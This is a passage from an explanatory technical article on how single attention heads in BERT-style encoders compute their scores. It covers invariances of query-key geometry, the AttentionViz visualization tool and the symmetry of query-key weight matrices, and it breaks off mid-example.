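# Interpreting what individual attention heads compute in BERT-style encoders

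## What an attention head in BERT computes

BERT is a neural network that reads a passage of text and produces a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Other programs use these vectors to classify the passage or to find similar ones. Devlin, Chang and colleagues built BERT at Google (*BERT*, 2018) from the encoder half of the transformer, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. For each token, a head assigns a weight to every token in the passage and outputs a weighted mixture of information from them. BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in all.

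Researchers have tried since 2019 to say what individual heads contribute. This has proved harder than one might expect for a component small enough to write down completely.

### From text to hidden states

BERT first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model treats as single units. Its vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens. BERT's input format also includes a special token, [CLS], at the start of the input and another, [SEP], at the end of each segment. An input can have two segments, such as a question and a passage that may answer it. For example, the pair "the cat slept" and "it was warm" becomes nine tokens: [CLS] the cat slept [SEP] it was warm [SEP].

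Each token is first represented by the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token's identity, one for its position in the input and one for the segment it belongs to. In BERT-base, this sum has 768 components. Each layer replaces it with a new vector of the same length, called the token's hidden state at that layer. As the layers combine information from different tokens, the hidden states become mixtures. In the eighth layer, the vector at the position of "cat" may carry much information about "slept" and "warm". A head in that layer that attends to "cat" attends to this mixture, which is easy to forget when a diagram labels the position only with the word.

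BERT's weights come mostly from masked-word training, in which the model has to restore hidden words from their surroundings. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random for prediction. They replaced 80% of those with a mask token, swapped 10% for a random token and left 10% unchanged. They didn't mask every chosen token because the mask token never appears when people later use the model, and they wanted to reduce that mismatch. BERT also learned to tell whether the second segment of its input followed the first in the source text or came from elsewhere. Neither task specifies what any head should compute, so any division of labour among the 144 heads is a by-product of training.

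### One head, step by step

A head begins by making three shorter vectors from each hidden state. Write $x_i$ for the hidden state of token $i$, as a row of 768 numbers. As Bonino, Ghione and Cirrincione (2025), in *The Geometry of BERT*, set it out, the head computes

$$q_i = x_i W_Q + b_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K + b_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V + b_V$$

These are the token's query, key and value vectors. Each has 64 components, so each weight matrix $W$ is 768 by 64, and each bias $b$ is a fixed list of 64 numbers that the head adds for every token. Every head has its own three matrices and three biases. The names come from lookup tables, but where a lookup table finds the key that matches a query and returns the value stored under it, an attention head returns a blend of all the values.

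Next the head compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$. It multiplies the two vectors component by component, adds up the products and divides by the square root of their length:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}$$

The attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, divided by 8. Vaswani and colleagues explained the division by supposing that the components of the query and key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their dot product would then have variance 64 and so a typical size of 8. Scores that large would push the softmax towards all-or-nothing weights, which leave almost no gradient for training. Dividing by 8 brings the typical size back to 1.

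The softmax function then turns the scores from one token into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over every token in the input, including the special tokens and token $i$ itself. A BERT head can therefore attend to later tokens, while decoder models such as the GPT series block this by setting those tokens' scores to minus infinity. Because of this difference, findings about heads in one kind of model need checking before anyone applies them to the other.

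With the weights in hand, the head adds up the value vectors in proportion:

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

This vector of 64 numbers is the head's output for token $i$. The layer concatenates the outputs of its 12 heads, which gives 768 numbers again, and multiplies them by another matrix, the output projection. This is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own 64-by-768 slice of the matrix and adding the 12 results, so each head's contribution to the sum can be computed separately.

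The layer adds this sum to its input hidden state and normalizes the result, rescaling each token's vector to a standard mean and spread. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, and the layer adds and normalizes again. Information therefore passes between tokens in BERT only through the attention heads.

### A worked example

Two-dimensional vectors are enough to see the arithmetic. Take a token whose query is (2, 0) and an input of three tokens whose keys are (1, 1), (0, 2) and (2, −1). The dot products are 2, 0 and 4. Dividing by √2, because the vectors now have two components, gives scores of about 1.41, 0 and 2.83. The exponentials of these are 4.11, 1 and 16.92, which add up to 22.03, and dividing each by the total gives attention weights of about 0.19, 0.05 and 0.77. (They add to 1.01 only through rounding.)

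The second token keeps a weight of 0.05 although its key has nothing in common with the query. Softmax never returns exactly zero and the weights must sum to 1, so a head has to distribute its full weight across the tokens even when no key matches the query well. Without the division by √2, the weights would have been 0.12, 0.02 and 0.87, which is noticeably more lopsided even with vectors this short.

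If the three tokens have the value vectors (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0.5), the head output is 0.19 times the first plus 0.05 times the second plus 0.77 times the third, or about (0.56, 0.47). The third token has about four times the weight of the first, but its value vector is so short that it contributes a vector of length 0.38, compared with 0.56 for the first. An attention map of this head would show a thick line to the third token and a thin one to the first, even though the first contributes more to the output.

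The example also shows why some of the biases drop out. Adding 5 to all three scores would multiply all three exponentials by the same factor and leave the weights as they were. Bonino and colleagues use this property to simplify the score. Written out in full, and leaving aside the division by 8, the dot product of a query and a key has four terms:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i W_Q W_K^T x_j^T + b_Q W_K^T x_j^T + x_i W_Q b_K^T + b_Q b_K^T$$

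The last two terms do not involve token $j$, so they are the same for every key that token $i$ could attend to and cancel in the softmax. The key bias appears only in these terms, so it has no effect on the attention weights. The second term depends only on token $j$, and raises or lowers that token's score by the same amount for every query. Only the first term compares the two tokens. It contains the product $W_Q W_K^T$, the query-key matrix, which determines a head's scores apart from the bias terms.

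### BERT and its successors

Most research on single heads concerns BERT itself, but three related models are also relevant. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, repeated BERT's training more carefully and concluded that the original was "significantly undertrained". According to the review *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), RoBERTa kept the architecture, dropped the task of judging whether one segment follows another, and trained for longer on about ten times as much data. A RoBERTa head therefore performs exactly the computation described above, with different numbers in its matrices.

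MiniLM is a family of small models made by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. MiniLM models are trained to imitate the larger model's self-attention too, and *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) lists imitating self-attention among the standard ways to distil an encoder. This matters for interpretation because attention patterns are partly a training target in MiniLM models but not in BERT.

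ModernBERT, introduced in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024), differs most from the original BERT. Its query, key and value projections have no biases, so only the first of the four terms above remains. It replaces BERT's position vectors with rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. A token can attend only within a sliding window of 128 tokens, except in every third layer, where it can attend to the whole input of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 512 for BERT. The base version has 22 layers, but its hidden states still have 768 components and it uses the same special tokens.

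Encoders are still used alongside chatbots because they need little compute to process large amounts of text. Warner and colleagues describe their use in search, in recognizing names and in screening out toxic prompts before a larger model answers. Park and colleagues add filtering training data for large language models and scoring outputs during reinforcement learning. Search engines typically work in two stages, according to the survey *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026). A fast method first narrows a large collection to a short list, and a slower model can then rank that list. Encoders are used in both stages. In the first, they turn each document into a vector in advance. In the second, they read the query and a document together, which would take far too long to do for millions of documents while a user waits.

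People choose encoders for such work partly for their performance and partly out of habit. *NeoMME* (2026) reports that Ettin, a project that trained encoders and decoders of matching shape on the same data, found the encoders stronger at classification and retrieval and the decoders stronger at generating text. theCUBE Research counted about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026 for *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, a sentence-comparison model released years earlier that Hugging Face tags as a BERT-type model. As Friedman points out in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, this figure measures file retrievals, not users.

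Park and colleagues' UltraBERT, from October 2026, set new records for encoders on standard classification and retrieval tests. Like BERT, it learns by restoring masked words, though its training mixes texts with 5% of the tokens masked and texts with 50%. Its heads still compare queries with keys.

### Four things to measure

The steps of the computation offer four places to take a measurement, and each suits a different question.

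An attention head first computes queries and keys. Recording them for a real text can show which tokens the head treats as similar, and whether a high attention score comes from a query and key pointing in the same direction or from one of them being long. These findings apply to the texts tested and may not hold for others.

The query-key matrix is fixed once the head is trained, so researchers can analyze it without running any text through the model. It determines which kinds of hidden state would score highly against which others, for every possible input. But many possible inputs never occur. The matrix may respond strongly to a direction in the 768-dimensional space that real hidden states rarely take, and researchers can't tell this from the matrix alone.

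Attention weights show where each token's mixture came from on a particular text. They are the easiest of the four to draw and by far the most studied. A text of 128 tokens yields 16,384 weights per head, or about 2.4 million across BERT-base. Any statement about what a head "usually" attends to summarizes these weights over many texts, so it depends on the choice of texts and the method of summarizing.

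The last measurement, the head's output, includes the value vectors, which the other three leave out, so it can show what the head adds to a token's representation. It is harder to interpret than an attention weight, which applies to a specific pair of tokens, because it is a list of 64 unlabeled numbers.

### Where a head attends and what it does

Vaswani and colleagues noted in 2017 that many of their model's attention heads seemed to follow the grammar and meaning of sentences. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) gave a reason for taking such patterns seriously, which is that an attention weight has a clear meaning. It is the weight one word receives when the model computes the next representation of another. This reading of the formula is correct, and it supports describing a head as, for example, linking direct objects to their verbs. Other evidence is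 needed to show the head's function, such as whether BERT uses it to work out who did what to whom.

A high attention weight may have little effect on BERT's output for several reasons. The value vector at the attended position may be short, another head in the same layer may supply the same information, or later layers may not use what the head added. In *A Primer in BERTology*, a survey of more than 150 studies, Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) noted that researchers disagreed about how well attention weights serve as explanations. They argued that in a model with many layers and non-linear steps between them, the patterns of single heads "do not provide a full picture". Clark and colleagues had found that heads in the middle layers gave much of their weight to [SEP], but that changes to that weight barely affected BERT's predictions.

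Evidence of what a head does has to come from changing the model's computation. The most direct method is ablation, which removes a head's contribution or replaces it with an average, then measures which predictions get worse. If the head that links objects to verbs matters for that relation, removing it should hurt predictions that depend on the relation more than it hurts others, and more than removing a randomly chosen head does.

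Describing a head by its attention can also make it look less important than it is. Some heads in BERT's lower layers give no word more than about a tenth of their attention, so their attention maps show no clear pattern. But Clark and colleagues point out that such a head outputs roughly an average over the whole sentence, and a later layer could well use that average to identify the sentence's topic.

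## Measuring how similar queries and keys are

Attention is often summarized as a token attending to the tokens whose keys are most similar to its query. The head computes this similarity as a dot product, but researchers who plot or cluster recorded queries and keys usually use cosine or distance, which match the everyday idea of two points being close together. Which key is most similar to a query can depend on which of the three measures is used. A head's attention weights also don't determine the cosines or distances between its queries and keys.

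### Dot product, cosine and distance

The dot product of a query and a key is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle θ between them:

$$q \cdot k = \|q\| \, \|k\| \cos\theta$$

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors, not their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Bonino and colleagues stress that BERT's scores depend on lengths as well as angles. For a single query, ‖q‖ is the same for every key, so cosine and the dot product can rank the keys differently only when the keys differ in length. A long key can then have a higher dot product than a shorter one that is closer to the query's direction.

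Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line from query to key. Expanding its square gives

$$q \cdot k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|q\|^2 + \|k\|^2 - \|q-k\|^2\right)$$

Serret and Grigori (2026), in *Kernel-based Interpolatory Methods for Context Compression of Attention Mechanisms*, use this identity to rewrite the attention weight. The query's own length cancels in the softmax. That leaves one factor that shrinks with distance and another that grows with the length of the key:

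$$a_{ij} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|q_i-k_j\|^2}{2\sqrt{64}}\right) \exp\left(\frac{\|k_j\|^2}{2\sqrt{64}}\right)$$

Serret and Grigori wanted to save memory in decoder models, but the identity holds for any head that takes dot products of queries and keys. Keys closer to the query get more weight, and keys with larger norms get extra weight that distance doesn't account for.

The worked example has a query (2, 0) and the keys (1, 1), (0, 2) and (2, −1), with attention weights of 0.19, 0.05 and 0.77. The keys' cosines with the query are 0.71, 0 and 0.89, and their distances from it are 1.41, 2.83 and 1.00. All three measures rank the third key first and the second key last, but it is easy to make the rankings differ without changing any attention weights.

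### Changes that leave every attention weight intact

Adding the same vector δ to every key changes the dot products to

$$q_i \cdot (k_j + \delta) = q_i \cdot k_j + q_i \cdot \delta$$

The extra term does not depend on $j$, so it cancels in the softmax, just as the key bias does.

Queries cannot be shifted in this way without changing the attention weights. Serret and Grigori show that adding δ to a query multiplies the exponential for key $j$ by $e^{\delta \cdot k_j/\sqrt{64}}$, a factor that differs from key to key. In the example, adding (0, 1) to the query changes the weights to 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40.

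Lengths are partly free too. Multiplying every query by a number $c$ and every key by $1/c$ leaves all the dot products as they were. This is a special case of a much larger freedom. Take any invertible 64-by-64 matrix $A$, and multiply each query by $A$ and each key by the transpose of its inverse, written $A^{-T}$. The two matrices cancel:

$$(q_i A) \cdot (k_j A^{-T}) = q_i A A^{-1} k_j^T = q_i \cdot k_j$$

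*On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves this for heads without biases. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) gives the version for heads with biases, such as BERT's, in which the matrices also act on the bias vectors. The query-key matrix also stays the same, so it can be used where cosines can't.

The table shows the result of applying each change to the example, where $A$ is the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The attention weights are 0.19, 0.05 and 0.77 in every row of the table.

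| Change | Query | Keys | Cosines | Distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | (1, 1), (0, 2), (2, −1) | 0.71, 0, 0.89 | 1.41, 2.83, 1.00 |
| Add (3, −1) to every key | (2, 0) | (4, 0), (3, 1), (5, −2) | 1.00, 0.95, 0.93 | 2.00, 1.41, 3.61 |
| Halve the query, double the keys | (1, 0) | (2, 2), (0, 4), (4, −2) | 0.71, 0, 0.89 | 2.24, 4.12, 3.61 |
| Apply $A$ and $A^{-T}$ | (2, 2) | (0, 1), (−2, 2), (3, −1) | 0.71, 0, 0.45 | 2.24, 4.00, 3.16 |

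Once (3, −1) is added, the key with 77% of the attention falls from first to last by cosine, and distance ranks the keys in the reverse order of their weights. Rescaling can't affect cosines, but here it makes the first key the nearest. The matrix puts the first key ahead on both measures. The head would produce the same output with any of the four versions, so none is more correct than the others. A reported cosine of 0.9 between a query and a key therefore depends on the coordinates that training produced, and other coordinates would have worked equally well.

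### How much of this freedom trained heads use

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theorem that largely rules out further changes of this kind for attention layers without biases. If two such layers give the same output for every possible input, one can be turned into the other by reordering its heads and applying invertible matrices within each head, one pair to queries and keys and another to values and the output projection. The theorem requires that the weight matrices have full rank and that no two heads share a query-key matrix, which is true for almost all settings of the weights. Adding position vectors to the input, as BERT does, doesn't change the result.

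ModernBERT uses rotary encoding, which treats a head's 64 components as 32 pairs. Tran and colleagues prove that $A$ can then only rotate and rescale each pair, which reduces its free numbers from 4,096 to 64. Rescaling some pairs more than others still changes cosines, so the problem is smaller in ModernBERT but remains.

An experiment in the same paper suggests that this freedom matters less in practice than the algebra allows. Tran and colleagues trained small BERT classifiers with six layers and four heads per layer. They reset the first attention layer and retrained it from different random starts, keeping the rest of the model frozen. Then they blended the weights of two retrained versions in various proportions and measured how much the loss rose. If the two versions perform the same computation in different coordinates, blending them directly should raise the loss, and putting them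 in the same coordinates first should reduce that rise.

On IMDB film reviews, matching up the heads alone left the rise in loss at 91% of its original size. Also allowing each head an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) cut it to 16%, and allowing any invertible matrix cut it to 10%. On DBPedia, another text classification dataset, the figures were 62%, 11% and 7%. Applying the same orthogonal matrix to queries and keys leaves their cosines and distances unchanged, so most of the difference between retrained heads seems not to affect these measures. However, the experiment covered only the first layer, and it aligned values and outputs along with queries and keys, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from queries and keys alone.

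### Comparing scores from different queries

The dot product survives scaling and the matrix $A$, which makes it a sounder measure than cosine or distance. Its weakness is the shift of the keys, which adds $q_i \cdot \delta$ to all of token $i$'s dot products and a different amount to those of another token. Only differences within one query's row of scores are safe from this. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states as a theorem that such differences fully determine attention. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) proves the converse too: two rows of scores give the same weights only if they differ by a single constant. Working backwards from the weights therefore recovers

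$$s_{ij} - s_{il} = \ln\frac{a_{ij}}{a_{il}}$$

and nothing more about the scores.

Comparing dot products across rows can be misleading. If another token in the example has the query (0, 4), its dot products with the original three keys are 4, 8 and −4. The first key now has the same dot product, 4, as the third key had with the query (2, 0). The third key got 77% of the attention in that row, but the first key gets only 6% in this one, because the second key scores so much higher. The new query's best dot product, 8, is twice the old query's best, but that difference isn't meaningful either. Adding (3, −1) to every key leaves the attention weights in both rows unchanged, yet the best dot products become 4 for the new query and 10 for the old one.

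Subtracting each row's mean from its scores removes the arbitrary constant. This is equivalent to subtracting the mean key from every key in the text before taking dot products. *WildCat* (2026), a method for approximating attention with less computation, recenters the keys this way for numerical accuracy, as do Serret and Grigori. The step is also useful for comparing scores from different queries.

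### Where queries and keys lie in trained models

If trained keys were spread evenly around zero, a shift of the keys would be only a theoretical worry. *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training* (2026) offers a check, developed for image models, that divides the length of the mean key by the average length of the keys. A ratio near 0 means the keys are well centered, and a ratio near 1 means a common vector dominates them. In the worked example, the shift raises the ratio from 0.64 to 0.96.

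In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) recorded queries and keys for 128 samples of Wikipedia text in MultiBERT, a set of retrained BERT models with checkpoints saved during training. The mean query and the mean key both drifted away from zero as training went on. They came to point in similar directions in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last layers, though in one head this began only after 8% of training. Attention grew sharper over the same period, with heads concentrating their weight on fewer tokens. They proposed that the drift of the means helps attention sharpen by making dot products larger.

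Only part of that explanation can be right. Write $\bar q$ and $\bar k$ for the mean query and mean key. Then

$$q_i \cdot k_j = q_i \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot (k_j - \bar k) + (q_i - \bar q) \cdot (k_j - \bar k)$$

The term containing the mean key is the same for every key, so the softmax removes it. Whether $\bar q$ and $\bar k$ point in similar or opposite directions therefore has no effect on the weights by itself. The mean query affects the weights through the middle term, which raises or lowers a key's score by the same amount for every query. In another experiment, Godey and colleagues added a common vector to all the inputs of an untrained BERT layer and saw attention sharpen. This too must have come from the shift in the queries, since the shift in the keys cancels. This sharpening directs every token's attention towards the same few keys.

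Decoder models show related patterns but differ widely. *KeyDiff* (2025) found negative cosines between the mean query and mean key in all the heads it examined. In *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (2026), Chen, Feng and colleagues measured average cosines between −0.58 and −0.73 at four layers of Llama 3.1 8B, but between −0.15 and 0.07 in Qwen3 8B. When they left out the first token, cosines between individual queries and keys stayed small even for the best-matched pairs.

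A head can strongly prefer one key over another even when the cosines between its queries and keys are small. Chen and colleagues give 15 to 20 as common bounds on the lengths of queries and keys, in heads whose vectors have 128 components. At those lengths, if two equally long keys differ by 0.1 in their cosine with a query, the key with the higher cosine gets between 7 and 34 times the attention weight of the other.

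### AttentionViz: plotting queries and keys together

Shift and scale complicate any report of distances, but *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses them as adjustable settings for a visualization. It collects the queries and keys that a head produces for many texts and draws them in one scatterplot, placing high-scoring pairs as close together as it can. Most earlier tools drew attention weights for one text at a time.

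For the language models, Yeh and colleagues sampled 200 sentences from each dataset, which gave about 10,000 points per head, half queries and half keys. They first added the same vector to every key so that the mean key equaled the mean query, because otherwise queries and keys often form separate clouds. This also removes any arbitrary shift left over from training. In the worked example, with the queries (2, 0) and (0, 4), the original keys and the shifted ones both end up at (1, 2.33), (0, 3.33) and (2, 0.33). The cosines are then 0.39, 0 and 0.99 for the query (2, 0), and 0.92, 1.00 and 0.16 for (0, 4). For each query, the cosines now rank the keys in the same order as the attention weights.

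The scale $c$ matters when queries and keys differ in length. In GPT-2, a decoder, the average query was shorter than the average key by 4.59, so a plot could show queries clustered tightly inside a more widely spread group of keys. In BERT the gap was only 0.41. Yeh and colleagues choose the $c$ that gives the strongest correlation between dot products and distances, with more weight on pairs that are close together because viewers will notice those. They keep the matrix $A$ as it was learned in training, so two heads with identical attention could still produce different plots.

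The last step reduces 64 dimensions to two or three. Users can choose t-SNE or UMAP, which are designed to keep neighboring points close together, or PCA, which keeps the directions along which the points vary most. A grid shows the plots for all 144 heads of BERT. Clicking on a plot enlarges it, and clicking on a point opens the sentence it came from, with lines showing the attention weights. Users can also color the points by position in the sentence, or search for a word and see where it appears in every head's plot.

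Yeh and colleagues checked whether closeness between queries and keys is a good proxy for attention by computing the rank correlation between cosine distance and dot product in each head. A value of −1 would mean that closer pairs always have higher dot products. On sentences from the Wiki-Auto dataset, the mean correlation was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2. Euclidean distance generally gave weaker correlations.

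Several shapes recurred in BERT. Some heads in layer 3 formed spirals. In head 9's spiral, position in the sentence increased from the outside to the inside, and the sentence view showed each token attending to the next. Other positional heads formed small clumps, which often depended even more tightly on position. Yeh and colleagues thought that whether a head forms a spiral or clumps might depend on whether tokens attend to one neighboring position or several.

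In heads where the clouds of queries and keys overlapped heavily, tokens typically attended to themselves and to other occurrences of the same token, so these are matching heads. Searching for a word was a quick way to tell them from positional heads, because the results formed one cluster in matching heads and scattered in positional ones.

The shapes were highly consistent across datasets, with one exception. In a dataset of sentence pairs that tests whether one sentence implies another, some later heads formed layered bands, and the start, middle and end of the text received most of the attention. Yeh and colleagues suggested that these heads locate the boundary between the two sentences. BERT's input format puts a [SEP] token at that boundary, so a head that only attends to [SEP] might produce much the same pattern.

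### How far to trust the plots

The correlation of −0.938 is a weaker test than it may seem. A dot product is a cosine multiplied by two lengths, so any head whose queries and keys vary little in length will score close to −1, whatever it computes. The figure is also an average over heads, so individual heads may have much weaker correlations. Rank correlation is not very sensitive to changes among the top-ranked keys, which receive most of the attention. The sampled sentences average about 25 tokens, and if the most attended of 25 keys dropped to fifth place while the others kept their order, the rank correlation would still have a magnitude of 0.99.

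As the derivation above shows, aligning the means removes the mean query, and with it the preference for certain keys that all queries share. The Euclidean distance between a query and a key then depends only on $q_i - \bar q$ and $k_j - \bar k$. A head that sends most tokens to [SEP] may depend heavily on this preference. In an extreme case, where every query in the worked example is (2, 0), alignment puts the three keys at distances of 0.33, 1.67 and 1.94 from the queries, and the key with 77% of the attention is the farthest away. PCA plots lose this information entirely, but cosine similarity keeps some of it because it measures angles from the origin, which may be one reason why it gave the stronger correlations.

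Flattening the points to two dimensions distorts them further. PCA discards any differences between keys that lie outside the directions it keeps, even if the head's scores depend on them. t-SNE and UMAP can separate points that were close, and the sizes of their clusters and the gaps between them are unreliable. A spiral is good evidence that tokens at neighboring positions have similar vectors, but the coiling may come from the projection. Yeh and colleagues linked the spiral to the helix traced by the original transformer's position vectors, which are computed from sines and cosines. BERT learns its position vectors instead, so the link would need to be checked for BERT. The plot also combines points from all 200 sentences, so a query may appear beside a key from another sentence, which it could never attend to.

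Yeh and colleagues evaluated the tool through interviews. Before settling the design, they asked five machine learning researchers what they needed. Two of these researchers later tried the tool, along with an interpretability researcher and a doctoral student in vision science. The grid of all heads impressed several of the experts, and two noticed without prompting that many GPT-2 heads attend mostly to the first token. The interviews are good evidence about usability, but the experts' agreement that a spiral is striking can't confirm what the head does. They had seen a demonstration and some of the findings before they commented, and nobody asked them to predict a head's behavior from its plot and then checked the answer. One expert raised this problem, asking of the projections, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?"

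The sentence view answers part of that question, because it displays the actual attention weights. Yeh and colleagues also compared the query and key weights of one head in an image model, where the plot suggested that each image patch attended to itself. The weights were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.94. Matching weights mean that queries and keys must be alike, but a mismatch doesn't rule out similarity, because a suitable $A$ could make them look unrelated without changing the attention.

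Even if distance matched attention perfectly, AttentionViz would not show what a head contributes to the model, because it leaves out value vectors. Two heads with identical queries and keys would produce identical plots even if one had value vectors of zero and added nothing. Yeh and colleagues suggest including value vectors in future work.

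## Reading a head's query-key weight matrix

A head's query-key matrix does not depend on the arbitrary coordinates of its queries and keys. Write it as

$$M = W_Q W_K^T$$

In BERT-base, a head's query-key matrix $M$ has 768 rows and 768 columns. Ignoring the biases and the division by 8, the attention score from token $i$ to token $j$ is $x_i M x_j^T$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the tokens' hidden states. The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ of $M$ is the weight on the product of component $a$ of $x_i$ and component $b$ of $x_j$ in that score.

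The 589,824 entries of M can't vary independently, because $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have only 64 columns each, which limits the rank of M to at most 64. A query depends on at most 64 directions in the hidden state, and changes orthogonal to all of them don't affect it. Keys are limited in the same way, usually to a different set of directions. Two heads in one layer can therefore compare quite different properties of the same tokens.

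### Why M is not a similarity measure in the strict sense

Bonino and colleagues call M a "similarity measure matrix". The usual mathematical measure of similarity between vectors is an inner product, which must be symmetric, so that comparing $x$ with $y$ gives the same result as comparing $y$ with $x$, and positive, so that every nonzero vector has a positive product with itself. M need not meet either condition. A head can give verbs a high score for their objects without giving objects a high score for their verbs, and a token's score for itself can be negative.

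A token's score for itself is the dot product of its query and key. Bonino and colleagues note that M allows this self-score to be negative, and O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, proves that this is true of practically every head with BERT's dimensions. If the 64 query directions and 64 key directions are independent, which 768 dimensions leave ample room for, some possible hidden state has a key equal to its query, giving a positive self-score, and another has a key exactly opposite to its query, giving a negative one. Only exceptional weights, such as identical $W_Q$ and $W_K$, rule this out.

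### Symmetric and skew-symmetric parts

Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part S and a skew-symmetric part N:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}(M + M^T), \qquad N = \tfrac{1}{2}(M - M^T)$$

S adds the same amount to the score from $i$ to $j$ as to the score from $j$ to $i$. N adds opposite amounts to the two, and nothing to a token's score for itself. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

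The squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. It is 5 for the symmetric part S and 2 for the skew-symmetric part N. The squared norms of the two parts always add up to that of M, which is 7 here. The trace of M, the sum of its diagonal entries, is 3 and comes entirely from S, because N has zeros on its diagonal.

Suppose token *a* has the hidden state (1, 0) and token *b* has (0, 1). The score is 2 from *a* to itself, 1 from *a* to *b*, 1 from *b* to itself, and −1 from *b* to *a*. Each token's score is higher for itself than for the other token, and the skew-symmetric part makes the score from *a* to *b* higher than the score from *b* to *a*.

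*Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026), a paper on models that combine images and text, interprets S as mutual content similarity and N as directional attention. The scores from S are mutual, but symmetry does not imply similarity. For example, minus the identity matrix is symmetric, but it gives *a* a score of −1 with itself and 0 with *b*, so similar tokens get lower scores. A symmetric M also does not make the attention weights mutual, because the softmax normalizes each token's row of scores separately and the query bias can favor one of the two tokens.

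Tokens that are alike along an eigenvector of S raise each other's scores if its eigenvalue is positive and lower them if it is negative. Counting the positive and negative eigenvalues doesn't help interpret a head, because O'Desky shows that S generically has equal numbers of each. In BERT-base, 64 are positive, 64 are negative, and the other 640 are zero. Migliarini had earlier noticed that 33 of the 64 largest eigenvalues in one GPT-2 head were negative, and suggested that they made the head suppress attention to similar tokens.

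Heads can be told apart only by the sizes of their eigenvalues. O'Desky examined 9,512 heads in 14 decoder models and found that the positive eigenvalues outweighed the negative ones in 57% of heads, the negative outweighed the positive in 14%, and the two were close to balanced in the rest. The theorem also applies to BERT, but the percentages may be different there.

### Why masked-word training might produce symmetry

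Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, argue that a model's training task shapes M. When token $j$ helps to predict token $i$, a training step adds to M some multiple of $x_i^T x_j$, the 768-by-768 matrix of all products of their components. If $i$ also helps to predict $j$, the step adds a second term:

$$\Delta M \propto \beta_{ij}\, x_i^T x_j + \beta_{ji}\, x_j^T x_i$$

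For *a* and *b* above, one term changes only the top-right entry of M and the other only the bottom-left entry. If their coefficients are equal, the sum of the two terms is symmetric. A decoder predicts tokens only from earlier ones, so each pair of tokens contributes only one of the terms.

Saponati and colleagues assume that the two coefficients have the same sign and similar sizes, because predicting either token from the other should involve similar information. This isn't always true. "Francisco" makes a preceding "San" almost certain, but several city names can follow "San".

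Masking weakens the argument further. Both terms appear only when BERT is predicting both tokens of a pair, and it predicts only 15% of its tokens. Saponati and colleagues estimate that there are about 25% as many of these two-way contributions as one-way ones at typical masking rates, and their formula gives 18% at BERT's rate. In 64% of the pairs where BERT predicts both tokens, both words have been replaced by mask tokens, so the first layer can learn little from them about which words go together.

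This count covers only attention by the tokens being predicted. In every layer but the last, attention by other tokens also affects the predictions indirectly, so training can adjust a pair's scores in both directions, but the derivation doesn't show that the two adjustments are equal. The derivation also omits the softmax and treats M as if training changed it directly, when training actually changes $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Even if the expression above were symmetric, the change in M would be guaranteed to be symmetric only if $W_Q W_Q^T$ equals $W_K W_K^T$. The theory gives a reason to expect some symmetry, but how much BERT has must be measured.

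### The symmetry score

Saponati and colleagues define the symmetry score of a matrix as

$$s = 2\,\frac{\|S\|^2 - \|N\|^2}{\|M\|^2}$$

The leading 2 appears to be a mistake. With it, a fully symmetric matrix scores 2, although the stated range is −1 to 1, with 1 for a symmetric matrix. The numerator is the trace of $M^2$, which equals $\|M\|^2$ for the identity matrix, so the proof is wrong to claim that it can't exceed half of $\|M\|^2$. Without the 2, the score has the stated range, and the example above scores 3/7, or 0.43, instead of 0.86.

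The scores in the paper fit either version, because none is above 0.77. BERT-base's median score of 0.51 means that the symmetric part accounts for about 76% of the squared norm if the calculation omitted the factor of 2, or about 63% if it included it. Comparisons between models hold either way.

A more serious limitation for anyone interested in single heads is that the score describes whole layers. Saponati and colleagues add up the query-key matrices of all the heads in a layer, score the sum and report the median over layers. No head uses this sum, since each applies its own softmax to its own scores. Two heads with the matrices

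$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

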